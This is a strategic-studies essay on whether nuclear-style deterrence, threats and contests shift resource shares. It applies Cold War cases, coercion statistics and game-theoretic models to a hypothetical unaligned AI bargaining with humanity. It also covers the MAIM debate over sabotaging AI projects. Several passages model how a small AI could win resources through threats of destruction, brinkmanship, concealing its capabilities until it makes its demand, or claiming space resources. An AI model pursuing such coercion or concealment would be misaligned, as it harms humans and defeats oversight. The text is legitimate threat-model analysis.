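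The superpowers came close to a clash over Egypt only once, in October 1973, when Moscow threatened to send troops to enforce a ceasefire and Washington put its nuclear forces on alert. Fear of war kept the troops out, but it had no influence on which patron Sadat preferred.

Angola was already in a three-way civil war when it became independent from Portugal in 1975. The Soviet Union armed one of the movements, the MPLA, and Cuba sent about 36,000 troops to support it. The CIA spent roughly $32 million on the other two, until Congress cut off the money. The MPLA took the government, but an American company, Gulf Oil, went on pumping Angola's plentiful oil while Cuban soldiers guarded the installations, and much of the oil went to the United States. American aid to the rebels resumed in 1986. Angola ended up owing Moscow about $5 billion, most of which Russia later wrote off.

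The Soviet Union used its own army in Afghanistan. It invaded in December 1979, replaced one communist leader with another and spent nine years trying to save the new one from a rebellion. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers and perhaps a million Afghans died. The Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, put the cost at about 5 billion roubles a year, or roughly half a percent of Soviet output. The United States spent about $3 billion over the decade arming the rebels, and Saudi Arabia spent about as much. Pakistan passed the weapons to the rebels, and Washington kept aiding Pakistan while it worked on a nuclear bomb. The communist government in Kabul fell four months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

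Together these three countries produced less than 1% of world output, so a power that had won all three and taken a tenth of their output would have gained less than 0.1% of the world's. Neither superpower came close to doing that, and money mostly flowed from the patron to the client. The winner gained ports, airfields, votes at the United Nations, and the satisfaction of denying these to the other side.

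A proxy war could also hurt a rival by making it spend money. But if the Soviet Union had invested all the money it spent in Afghanistan at a 10% return, its economy would have grown about 0.05 percentage points faster a year. Its growth gap with the United States was well over one point. On these figures, the gains from proxy wars were mostly the costs they imposed on the rival, and those costs were too small to explain much of the change in shares.

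In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force to keep any outside power from controlling the Persian Gulf. The United States did not own the Gulf, but the region had more than half of the world's known oil. The threat was fairly believable because everyone knew what the oil was worth and Carter had said in advance which act he would treat as an attack, though nobody made a similar announcement about Angola.

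### Safe at the top, dangerous below

Deterrence did not prevent these wars, and some strategists think it encouraged them. Michael Krepon recounts the history of this idea in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). In 1954 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart surmised that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. The usual citation is a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who reported that strategists often said that the more stable the nuclear balance was, the less stable the overall balance would be at lower levels of violence. Krepon notes that Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

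Robert Jervis wrote in 1984 that the more stable the balance is against all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of conflict. Maass connected this stability-instability paradox with salami tactics.

If neither side would ever use nuclear weapons over Angola, those weapons deter nobody from fighting there. But small wars can escalate, and a leader who starts one can't be sure that it won't. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that Jervis himself ended up closer to the second view. He didn't think that nuclear stability made conventional war more likely, because the challenger could never be certain of keeping control.

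The Cold War fits the paradox only loosely. Angola and Afghanistan came after the superpowers had reached rough nuclear parity, as the paradox predicts. But the Korean War began in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only just tested its first bomb. Krepon thinks big crises tend to come in the first fifteen years or so of a nuclear rivalry, before the two sides have worked out the rules. He also doubts that the balance was ever very stable, since both governments saw greater danger as the arms race accelerated.

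Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that the effect of nuclear stability depends on whether the stronger or the weaker side wants to change the status quo. In Cold War Europe, NATO feared an attack by a Soviet army it thought was stronger than its own. If such a war was unlikely to turn nuclear, the Soviet Union could expect to win it. NATO therefore tried to make nuclear escalation more likely by stationing American troops as a trip-wire and putting nuclear weapons where an invader would run into them.

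In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the border but is much weaker than India. If both sides were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any provocation with its whole army, and Pakistan would have to avoid provoking it. On Kapur's account, Pakistan could support the insurgency in Indian Kashmir, and send soldiers across the dividing line at Kargil in 1999, because a full-scale war might have gone nuclear. So the danger of nuclear war encouraged the smaller conflict, which is the opposite of Jervis's formula.

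Kapur's best evidence is his interview with Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister while Pakistan was acquiring the bomb. She told him that top army officers were convinced India could not respond with conventional war. Bailo and Goldsmith object that Bhutto was out of office during the Kargil war, and that believing in a deterrent isn't the same as being emboldened by it. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, in War on the Rocks, goes further and denies that the bomb emboldened Pakistan at Kargil.

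Whichever of them is right, Pakistan gained nothing there. Its troops had taken a strip of land 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a front of about 150 kilometres, but they withdrew within months after losing hundreds of men. Pakistan was also isolated diplomatically, and tension between its army and government contributed to a coup that October.

### Counting the fights

Statistical tests of the paradox have produced sharply conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of countries across the whole international system and found that when both had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely but risk-taking in lesser disputes increased. He took this as support for the paradox.

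*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2013) reexamines an earlier estimate that pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller reran the analysis and found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using what they considered better methods, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. The nuclear pairs were also not more likely to have smaller clashes, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the two countries had clashed before they got nuclear weapons.

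Another of Bell and Miller's findings bears more directly on unclaimed influence. Nuclear states seemed to have more low-level conflicts with countries that lacked the bomb, often countries they had never fought before. Bell and Miller argue that a state's interests expand when it acquires nuclear weapons, so it gets into disputes in new places. But when Kyungwon Suh reanalysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, he found that this emboldening effect was not robust.

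The strongest evidence for the paradox is in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an unpublished draft by Kroenig and Trager (2015). Their model has two states that can start a conventional war and must then decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. If one state could destroy most of the other's arsenal by striking first, it would be tempted to do so once a war began. The other would expect this and want to fire before it lost its weapons. Both can see where a conventional war would lead, so in the equilibrium Kroenig and Trager consider most realistic, neither starts one. If both arsenals can survive a first strike, the temptation disappears and a conventional war becomes a real option.

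They then looked at pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. In their basic measure, a pair was stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and unstable if one could not. Stability was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a dispute, compared with unstable pairs. But the sample contained only 46 disputes, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Kroenig and Trager also admit that the paradox can reverse in models where nuclear war happens by chance. The risk may then restrain the stronger side and embolden the weaker one, much as Kapur describes.

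Bailo and Goldsmith thought most of this work made the wrong comparisons. Rauchhaus's method gives Botswana and Costa Rica, which have nothing to fight about, as much weight as India and Pakistan. The case studies have the opposite problem, since scholars keep choosing the United States and the Soviet Union, or India and Pakistan, because those rivalries seem to fit.

They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons. They built an artificial pair from other rivals, weighted so that its record of conflict and other characteristics matched India and Pakistan's before 1990, and compared the two pairs after that date. Their measure of conflict ran from 0 to 6, combined hostility with deaths, and was averaged over five years. The data covered 1954 to 2010.

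| Pair | Both nuclear from | Largest parts of the artificial pair | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Clearly higher than in the artificial pair |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | About the same |
| North Korea and United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Lower |

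Only one of the three cases therefore supports the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith call the evidence for it "far from conclusive". Scholars had already singled out that rivalry because it seemed to fit the paradox. The result may also have another explanation, because the Kashmir insurgency had local causes and began about when Pakistan got the bomb. The North Korean result rests on only four years of data. I would put little weight on any one of these results.

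All these studies count disputes or grade them by hostility and deaths. A clash that moves a border can get the same score as one that doesn't, so even clear evidence for the paradox wouldn't show whether anyone's share had changed.

### Ukraine and after

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the argument. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh, 2022) lists it among several recent actions that seem to show nuclear weapons making their owners more aggressive. *Ignore the Paradox*, a commentary on the war published in E-International Relations by the researchers who did the synthetic-control study, calls the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

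Strictly speaking, the war in Ukraine isn't a case of the paradox, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, an article about the conflicts of 2025, proposes extending the paradox to wars like this one. In the extended version, nuclear powers that stand behind the two sides deter each other, which leaves room for a war involving states without nuclear weapons. This describes Ukraine fairly well. NATO countries have sent weapons but not armies, and Russia has not invaded the NATO countries that the weapons pass through.

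The gains again look small beside the costs. At the end of 2022 Russia held a little under a fifth of Ukraine, and over the next three years the front moved slowly. Before the invasion, Ukraine produced about 0.2% of world output. Russia's military spending in 2024 alone equaled roughly three-quarters of Ukraine's 2021 output. India and Pakistan fought with missiles and aircraft for four days in May 2025, and no territory changed hands.

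### Sunlight

The contests so far were over inhabited places, which is much of the reason they brought such poor returns. A government won over by a superpower expects aid and protection, and it can switch sides, as Egypt's did under Sadat. A superpower competing for sunlight would not have to provide such aid or risk such a defection.

Separately from his argument about larger economies growing faster, Tom Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that a country could outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody holds yet. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the important case is solar energy in space. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, so a country that captured it could increase its output about a billionfold if it didn't run out of raw materials. It would then hold more than 99.9% of all resources in the solar system, and could plausibly go on to control what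 lies beyond. It might do this without taking anything from another country.

Suppose a side has a share $s$ of what exists now, which totals $E$, and takes a fraction $f$ of the new resources, which total $R$. Its final share is

$$\frac{sE + fR}{E + R}.$$

If $R$ is a billion times $E$, this is almost exactly $f$. The present share $s$ matters only if it affects how much of the new resources a side can take.

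Davidson leaves open how $f$ depends on $s$. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the solar system, in which case shares stay the same. Other countries would have good reason to insist on this, since a country that took everything could dominate them afterwards. But moving first may also give a large advantage, so that the country with 60% of output ends up with more than 90% of the solar system.

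If each side takes unclaimed resources in proportion to its size, the division preserves the shares at that time, not the 99 to 1 split Christiano starts with. In the earlier example with a ten-point growth gap, humans were down to half of all resources after 46 years. If the two sides divided the solar system then, humans would get half of it.

Davidson gives an example of how a temporary lead can become permanent this way. Suppose one country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Normally it would reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system before they do, it keeps its 90% share of output.

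If whoever moves first takes everything, humans might still keep 99% in expectation. With Christiano's 99 human groups and one unaligned AI all equally likely to move first, humans have a 99% chance of winning everything, although one group would own it and the other 98 would depend on its generosity. The argument fails if speed matters more than size. Carlsmith's locust gained very little from growing 1% faster when each side could keep what it reached, but in a race with one prize, being 1% faster could be enough to win. Humans could then keep their 99 units on Earth safely while their share of all resources fell to about a billionth.

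### What the threat would have to cover

Davidson doesn't discuss whether a threat could force a proportional division, but an ordinary deterrent would help produce one. Launch sites and spacecraft are holdings, and if attacking them would bring retaliation, a leader can't stop the others from going into space as well. If moving first brings no special advantage, protecting everyone's freedom to compete in this way may be enough to keep the division roughly proportional.

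If moving first does bring an advantage, the threat also has to deter the rival from taking too much, which is much harder. Like Carter in 1980, the side making the threat would need to announce a line in advance, but the line would mark an amount (say, 60% of the sunlight) rather than a place. The two sides could agree on such a line by treaty. Without a treaty, each step past the line would look like one more solar panel, and the side making the threat would face the same problem as a defender against encroachment, with the added difficulty that its rival would not be taking anything from it.

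The threat would also have to work early. A billionfold expansion takes about thirty doublings, and a rival that gets ten doublings ahead is about a thousand times larger. By then the threat would have to make the rival give something up, which is compellence rather than deterrence. Retaliation also needs a target, and at first the rival's factories and computers are on Earth, within reach. But an AI that had moved everything it needed into space could accept losing them, while humans would still depend on the Earth for a long time, perhaps forever.

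It is also unclear whether humans would carry out the threat. Davidson suggests that the leading country might credibly promise not to infringe anyone else's sovereignty. A government that believed this promise would be choosing between a war that could kill most of its citizens and a peace in which they kept everything they had and got richer while somebody else took the rest of the solar system. Most governments would choose peace. A paperclip maximiser in the same position might well fight, because nearly all the paperclips it could make depend on resources outside the Earth. So a threat over unclaimed resources could protect the AI's 1% share more reliably than the humans' 99%.

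## Does the power to threaten itself move shares?

A side that can deter an attack can also use the same weapons to make demands. The seventh failure on Christiano's list is a minority that threatens to destroy the universe unless it gets an even split. If the minority holds 1% of the world's resources, those who hold the other 99% can't copy its threat, since they would gain nothing from an even split and would lose 99 times as much as the minority if they carried out the threat.

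The threat needn't lead to violence. In the discussion under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, the inventor of the button game uses that game to argue that easy negotiation would not rescue strategy-stealing. The players reach an efficient outcome without taking any risk, but the more cautious or altruistic player still gets the worse deal.

### What a threat is worth

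How much a side can gain by threatening depends on what each side would have if talks failed. In John Nash's bargaining solution, when both sides value every extra unit equally, each gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds. Suppose humans and an unaligned AI are bargaining over 100 units.

| If they don't agree | Humans' fallback | AI's fallback | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
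| Each side keeps what it has | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Everything is destroyed | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The AI is destroyed, with half of what humans hold | 49.5 | 0 | about 75 | about 25 |

The starting holdings affect the split only by changing the fallbacks. If humans believe a threat of total destruction, the second row applies instead of the first, and the result is Christiano's even split.

Humans could get less than half. An AI that wants paperclips may value its hundredth unit of resources as much as its first, but people usually value each additional unit of wealth less. If the value of resources to humans rises only with the square root of the amount, the same rule gives them a third, because they are more anxious than the AI to avoid ending up with nothing.

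Humans have reason to doubt the threat, because an AI that destroys everything loses its own unit too. Once humans have refused, it does better by keeping the unit than by ending the world.

### Threatening a risk

Schelling's answer to this problem was brinkmanship, in which a side that can't credibly threaten disaster threatens to create a risk of it instead. He pictured two climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards the edge. Neither will jump, but one can move a little further down, where both might slip, and wait for the other to give in.

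Robert Powell, a political scientist, turned this into a series of formal models in which two sides take turns to raise the risk or back down. He measured each side's resolve by the greatest risk of disaster it would accept in order to win:

$$\text{resolve} = \frac{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of giving in}}{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of disaster}}.$$

Suppose disaster leaves both sides with nothing and the AI demands 49 of the humans' 99 units. Humans keep 99 units if they win and 50 if they give in, so they would accept up to a 49/99, or about 49%, risk of disaster rather than give in. The AI has 50 units if it wins and 1 if it gives in, so it would accept up to 98%. If the AI demanded only one unit, humans would accept up to about 1% and the AI up to 50%.

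If both sides know these numbers, humans give in at once and nobody runs any risk. The AI can then make another demand. Its advantage shrinks as it gets richer, because it has more to lose, and if its demands are small, the advantage disappears when the two sides have equal shares. Humans who foresee the whole series of demands will treat losing the first unit as losing 49, which raises their resolve from 1% to 49%, but the AI stands to gain the same 49 units and would still risk more.

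In Powell's models, much depends on whether the sides know each other's resolve. If they don't, each has a reason to hold out to look determined. The risk becomes real, and the less determined side sometimes wins because its rival overestimated its resolve. An AI and a human government would presumably know very little about each other's resolve.

The calculations also leave out anything humans could do to limit their losses in a war. If humans could expect to keep half of their holdings after a war, their resolve over the 49 units would rise to 99%, just above the AI's, but their resolve over a single unit would rise only to 2%.

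### What nuclear threats have won

Kroenig (2013) based a theory about nuclear arsenals on that last effect in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk and should win more crises. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001, divided into 52 observations of one state facing another, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

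Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in the same issue of the journal, and developed it in a 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. Its chapter *Standoffs* covers 210 compellent threats of military force between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states together, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

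Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. After adjusting for the stakes, conventional strength and a history of conflict, Sechser and Fuhrmann put the success rates at 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for the others, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The safest conclusion is that the weapons didn't help challengers, though the results aren't strong enough to conclude that they hurt.

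Nuclear powers were less likely than other states to make demands about territory or who should govern, the issues states care about most. These issues accounted for 51% of their threats, compared with 72% for other states, which is evidence against the worry that nuclear powers pick harder fights. Many of their failed threats were over small issues. For example, North Korea refused to release the crew of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979.

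Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for the failures. Nuclear weapons are no good for seizing a city or rescuing a hostage. Using them would bring sanctions and isolation and would encourage other states to arm. And the side making a compellent threat rarely has its survival at stake, so the target doubts that the threatening side would accept those consequences.

The two camps then argued on *Duck of Minerva*, a political science blog. Kroenig (2013) complained that almost nothing predicts success in his opponents' data, and that the few patterns there suggest weaker states make better threats. He thought the data were more likely to be at fault. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that conventional strength and stakes don't predict winners in his study either. They added that he had ignored allies and counted every crisis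 at least twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat. For example, the Soviet Union got its way over the Berlin Wall in 1961 although the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Kroenig had turned this into four cases in favour of superiority by comparing the Soviet arsenal with the British and French ones separately. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took allies into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

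Other researchers have not fully supported either finding. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more of them, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. A commentary in South Asian Voices extended Kroenig's analysis to the crises between India and Pakistan after 2001, where the link between superiority and victory seemed weaker. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical work on the subject as conflicting.

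A deeper problem with using success rates to measure shares is that they leave out the size of the demands. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva imagined strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. When both get their way half the time, the strong states gain 45% on average and the weak ones 15%. If nuclear powers demand more, as states with more leverage should, their share could grow even with an ordinary success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures on territory and leadership are some evidence against this, since nuclear powers seem to have demanded less, though the type of demand is only a rough guide to its size.

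Most of these threats also came from nuclear states without invoking nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases, that openly or tacitly invoked them. They judged three at least partly successful: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Both superpowers gained something over Cuba. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

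Downes and Glaser think the outcome depends on whether the target saw the threat coming. A state that knows its opponent is strong and determined can give way early, so the states still standing firm late in a crisis tend to be well matched, and their arsenals no longer predict who will win. A surprised target has had no chance to give way early, so a threat backed by a large nuclear advantage should work. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps this distinction and illustrates it with Japan and China. An AI that hid its capabilities until it made its demand, as we would expect from the concealment model, would surprise its target as the United States surprised Japan in August 1945.

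### Small states and large ones

Most of this evidence concerns strong states threatening weaker ones, but Christiano's case is the reverse. Weak states have often stood up to strong ones. Avey, in *Tempting Fate*, cites a count of 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between non-nuclear states. He argues that weak states have more room to defy a nuclear power because they pose less danger, which makes a nuclear strike less worthwhile, while a strong state without the bomb has to be more careful. Humans with 99% of the world's resources might therefore struggle to compel an AI with 1%, even before it had its own deterrent.

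Resisting is easier than extracting, though, and small nuclear states haven't extracted much. North Korea is probably the closest to an example of one that has. Between 1995 and 2008, while the two governments negotiated on and off about its nuclear programme, the United States gave it about $1.3 billion in aid. Roughly half was food, sent largely because of a famine. The total was about 0.01% of one year's American GDP, a significant sum for North Korea but far from an even split.

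This offers little reassurance about AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear coercion could work if the challenger had no conventional way to get what it wanted, had exceptionally high stakes, or would face unusually mild consequences for using the weapons. They think such conditions are extremely rare among states. An AI with 1% of resources that wanted the other 99% for paperclips would meet all three. It would have little hope of winning by ordinary force, nearly everything it could ever want would be at stake, and it would have no reason to mind diplomatic isolation unless that got in the way of its goal.

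### The paradox of power

A threat can also shift shares gradually, through what each side spends to make it. In *The Paradox of Power*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones, although we might expect the strong to get stronger. He argued that this happens because poorer contestants have good reason to put a larger fraction of their resources into the struggle.

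In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a worked version of it in code, gives the equations. In the simplest case, income is whatever the two sides put into production, and they divide it in proportion to what each spends on fighting. If the sides hold $R_1$ and $R_2$ and spend $F_1$ and $F_2$ on fighting, side 1 ends up with

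$$\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}\,\bigl(R_1+R_2-F_1-F_2\bigr).$$

Suppose the rich side has 99 units and the poor side has 1. The poor side puts its whole unit into fighting, because a unit of production would mostly benefit its rival. If the rich side also spends 1 unit on fighting, it gets half of the remaining 98, which is 49. If it spends 20, it gets 20/21 of 79, or about 75. The best it can do is to spend 9, which leaves 90 units of income. It gets nine-tenths of that, or 81 units, and the poor side gets the other tenth, or 9.

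In this version of the model, if the poor side starts with less than a quarter of the resources, its final share is the square root of its initial share. If it starts with a quarter or more, the two sides end up equal. When each round's income becomes the resources for the next, the poor side's share goes from 1% to 10%, then to about 32%, then to half. By then, fighting effort has used up so much that each side has only about 15 units. The poor side started with 1 unit and the rich side with 99.

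Economists often read such a model as an armed peace, in which both sides put their fighting effort into arsenals and then divide income according to who would probably win a war.

The model is an extreme case because it leaves all income open to the contest. A factory deep inside a well-defended country isn't exposed in this way. If each side instead keeps nine-tenths of what it produces and only the remaining tenth is contested, the poor side still puts everything into fighting, the rich side now spends about 2.2 units, and the poor side's share rises from 1% to about 3.2%. Under these assumptions, the poor side gains whenever the contested fraction of income is larger than its starting share, so humans would need at least 99% of income to be secure to keep their 99% share.

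The result also depends on how decisive the contest is. In the example, spending twice as much as a rival makes the odds 2 to 1. If it made the odds 4 to 1, the poorer side would end up with 3%, and if it made them 16 to 1, with a little under 1%. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its share only when conflict is decisive enough. Mutual deterrence probably belongs at the indecisive end, since under it even a large advantage in weapons doesn't let either side win.

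The rule that links spending to outcomes also matters. When outcomes depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything, so both must arm. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) analysed a version in which outcomes depend on the difference in effort instead. Depending on the circumstances, it leads to what he calls peace, submission, insurgency or war. The poor side therefore does not always gain as it does in the 99 to 1 example.

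### The price of staying armed

Arming also slows growth. In Powell's 1993 article *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, two states repeatedly divide their income between arms and consumption, and either can attack. For peace to last, each must give up enough consumption to arm so heavily that the other prefers peace to war. A side that wants to grow as fast as possible would have to give up investment instead, which would slow its growth.

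Who pays the heavier tax depends on what the deterrent costs each side. Suppose first that it costs everyone a fixed amount, $G$ units a year, and that all other income goes into growth at a rate $r$. A side with holdings $H$ then grows at

$$r - \frac{G}{H}.$$

With a return of 5% and a deterrent that costs 0.01 units a year, the AI with 1 unit grows at 4% and humans with 99 units grow at 4.99%. This gap in growth rates shrinks as the AI gets richer. The long-run effect is the same as if each side had given up 0.2 units at the start to fund its arsenal forever, which leaves the AI a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be and raises the human share from 99% to about 99.2%. If the deterrent cost more than 0.05 units a year, the AI's income wouldn't cover it, and the AI would have to run down its holdings or go without.

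Suppose humans have to spend in proportion to what they hold, because a rival can choose where to strike and they need to protect every place. If this costs them 0.2% of their holdings a year, they grow at 4.8% however rich they are. While the AI has less than 5 units, its fixed cost takes up a larger share of its holdings than that, so it grows more slowly than humans do. Above 5 units it grows slightly faster, and its share of the total slowly rises for as long as growth lasts.

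There is reason to think that the larger side does have to spend more on deterrence. Pierre Gallois, a French general who helped develop his country's nuclear doctrine, argued that a small country needs only to threaten more damage than it is worth to an invader. France didn't have to match the Soviet arsenal, because conquering France wasn't worth several Soviet cities. By this standard, a side with little worth taking needs only a small arsenal.

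The side with 99% of the resources can find it harder to deter the side with 1%. Suppose humans have 99 units and an AI has 1, both care only about their average result, and a surprise attack either wins everything or costs the attacker all it has. The AI will attack if its chance of success is above 1%. Humans, who would be risking 99 units to win 1, will attack only if theirs is above 99%. So the AI can deter humans with a force that has a slim chance of surviving their first strike, while humans need one that is almost certain to survive the AI's. Humans can't compensate by threatening a worse punishment, since the AI has only one unit to lose.

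Peace under these conditions may require heavy arming even between equals. In a model of two identical sides, Chang and Luo (2017, *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*) found that guarding a negotiated settlement can take more arms than fighting does, and can leave both sides with less to consume. Because the sides are identical, the extra arming doesn't change their shares. If the humans held 99 units and the other side held 1, and the arms needed grew with the amount to be guarded, the humans would have to do most of the extra arming.

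## Can growth itself be limited, by threat or by agreement?

An ordinary deterrent discourages attack but does not limit growth. Humans who expect an unaligned AI to outgrow them would need another way to protect their share of resources. They could threaten its means of growing or agree with it on limits.

### Threatening the data centres

The most developed proposal for limiting growth by threat concerns the race between states to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, because the rival might use it to invent weapons that made everyone else's useless.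 Other states would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run at first, and by destroying data centres if that failed. If every state expected this, none would dare to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

The analogy between MAD and MAIM is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained in reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Under MAD, each side promises to strike back after an attack, while under MAIM, states strike at a project before it has harmed anyone. They don't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. It also matters little whether the victim can tell who struck, since the prospect of failure can deter a developer whoever causes it. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement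 that is easier to verify.

Growth is normally hard to deter with threats, because it crosses no line and takes nothing from anyone. But MAIM draws a line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, and treats a rival's success as a danger to everyone else's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

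### Why stopping growth is compellence

A threat against a rival that hasn't begun an intelligence recursion can be deterrence, because the rival can comply by not beginning one. A demand to stop growing is compellence, because the growth is already under way. The rival has to halt its growth visibly and keep it halted, and it gives up more income every year it complies. Fewer than a third of the compellent threats Sechser and Fuhrmann counted succeeded, and most of those demanded something the target could do once.

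*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that in practice AI research approaches the line gradually. MIRI, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects the help that AI gives to AI researchers to increase smoothly, so a developer could move towards full automation in small steps. A government that waits for a clear violation will have to stop a process already under way, but one that acts sooner has to object to ordinary work, because a model that is very good at programming is probably also good at AI research.

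Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a more basic objection to MAIM within days of its publication. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project gets sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Let $V$ be the value of success, $q$ the chance that sabotage prevents it, and $c$ any further damage that the developer suffers by going on. Stopping is worth nothing, and going on is worth

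$$(1-q)V - c.$$

Even if the project has a 90% chance of failing, the developer should continue unless the further damage, $c$, exceeds a tenth of the prize. Hendrycks says the prize may be dominance over everyone. Making $c$ large enough probably means attacking things other than the project. MIRI warns that this would replace a fairly stable threat to make the project fail with a much more dangerous threat of general punishment.

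Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. States could direct their threats at the riskiest methods, giving the rival a reason to choose others. The rival would also have to divert money from research to protecting its project. If it ignored several rounds of escalating interference, everyone would know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but they concede that the threat may not stop one.

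### Seeing the line and reaching the target

A government that wants to enforce a limit has to know when its rival exceeds it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest things to watch. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American developers. Officials from both the outgoing and the incoming American administrations said they were surprised.

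Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that superintelligence is close, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and never get another chance to stop it. If both governments know how easy these mistakes are, each may fear that the other is about to attack, and attack first. Spying doesn't fully solve this, because an agent who can watch a rival's project can usually steal from it as well.

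Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. MIRI thinks their argument is circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, but MIRI considers such a threat unprecedented.

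The defenders of MAIM also think a line can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the first day of fully automated research might look like any other day at a data centre. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond.

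They are also confident that sabotage would work, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. MIRI is less confident, because developers can restore the last good version of a model after someone corrupts its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects and both continue more slowly.

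Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He works at RAND, as did his co-authors on the earlier commentary. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also a critic. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the two seem to be only months apart. If they are right, there is less reason to make threats.

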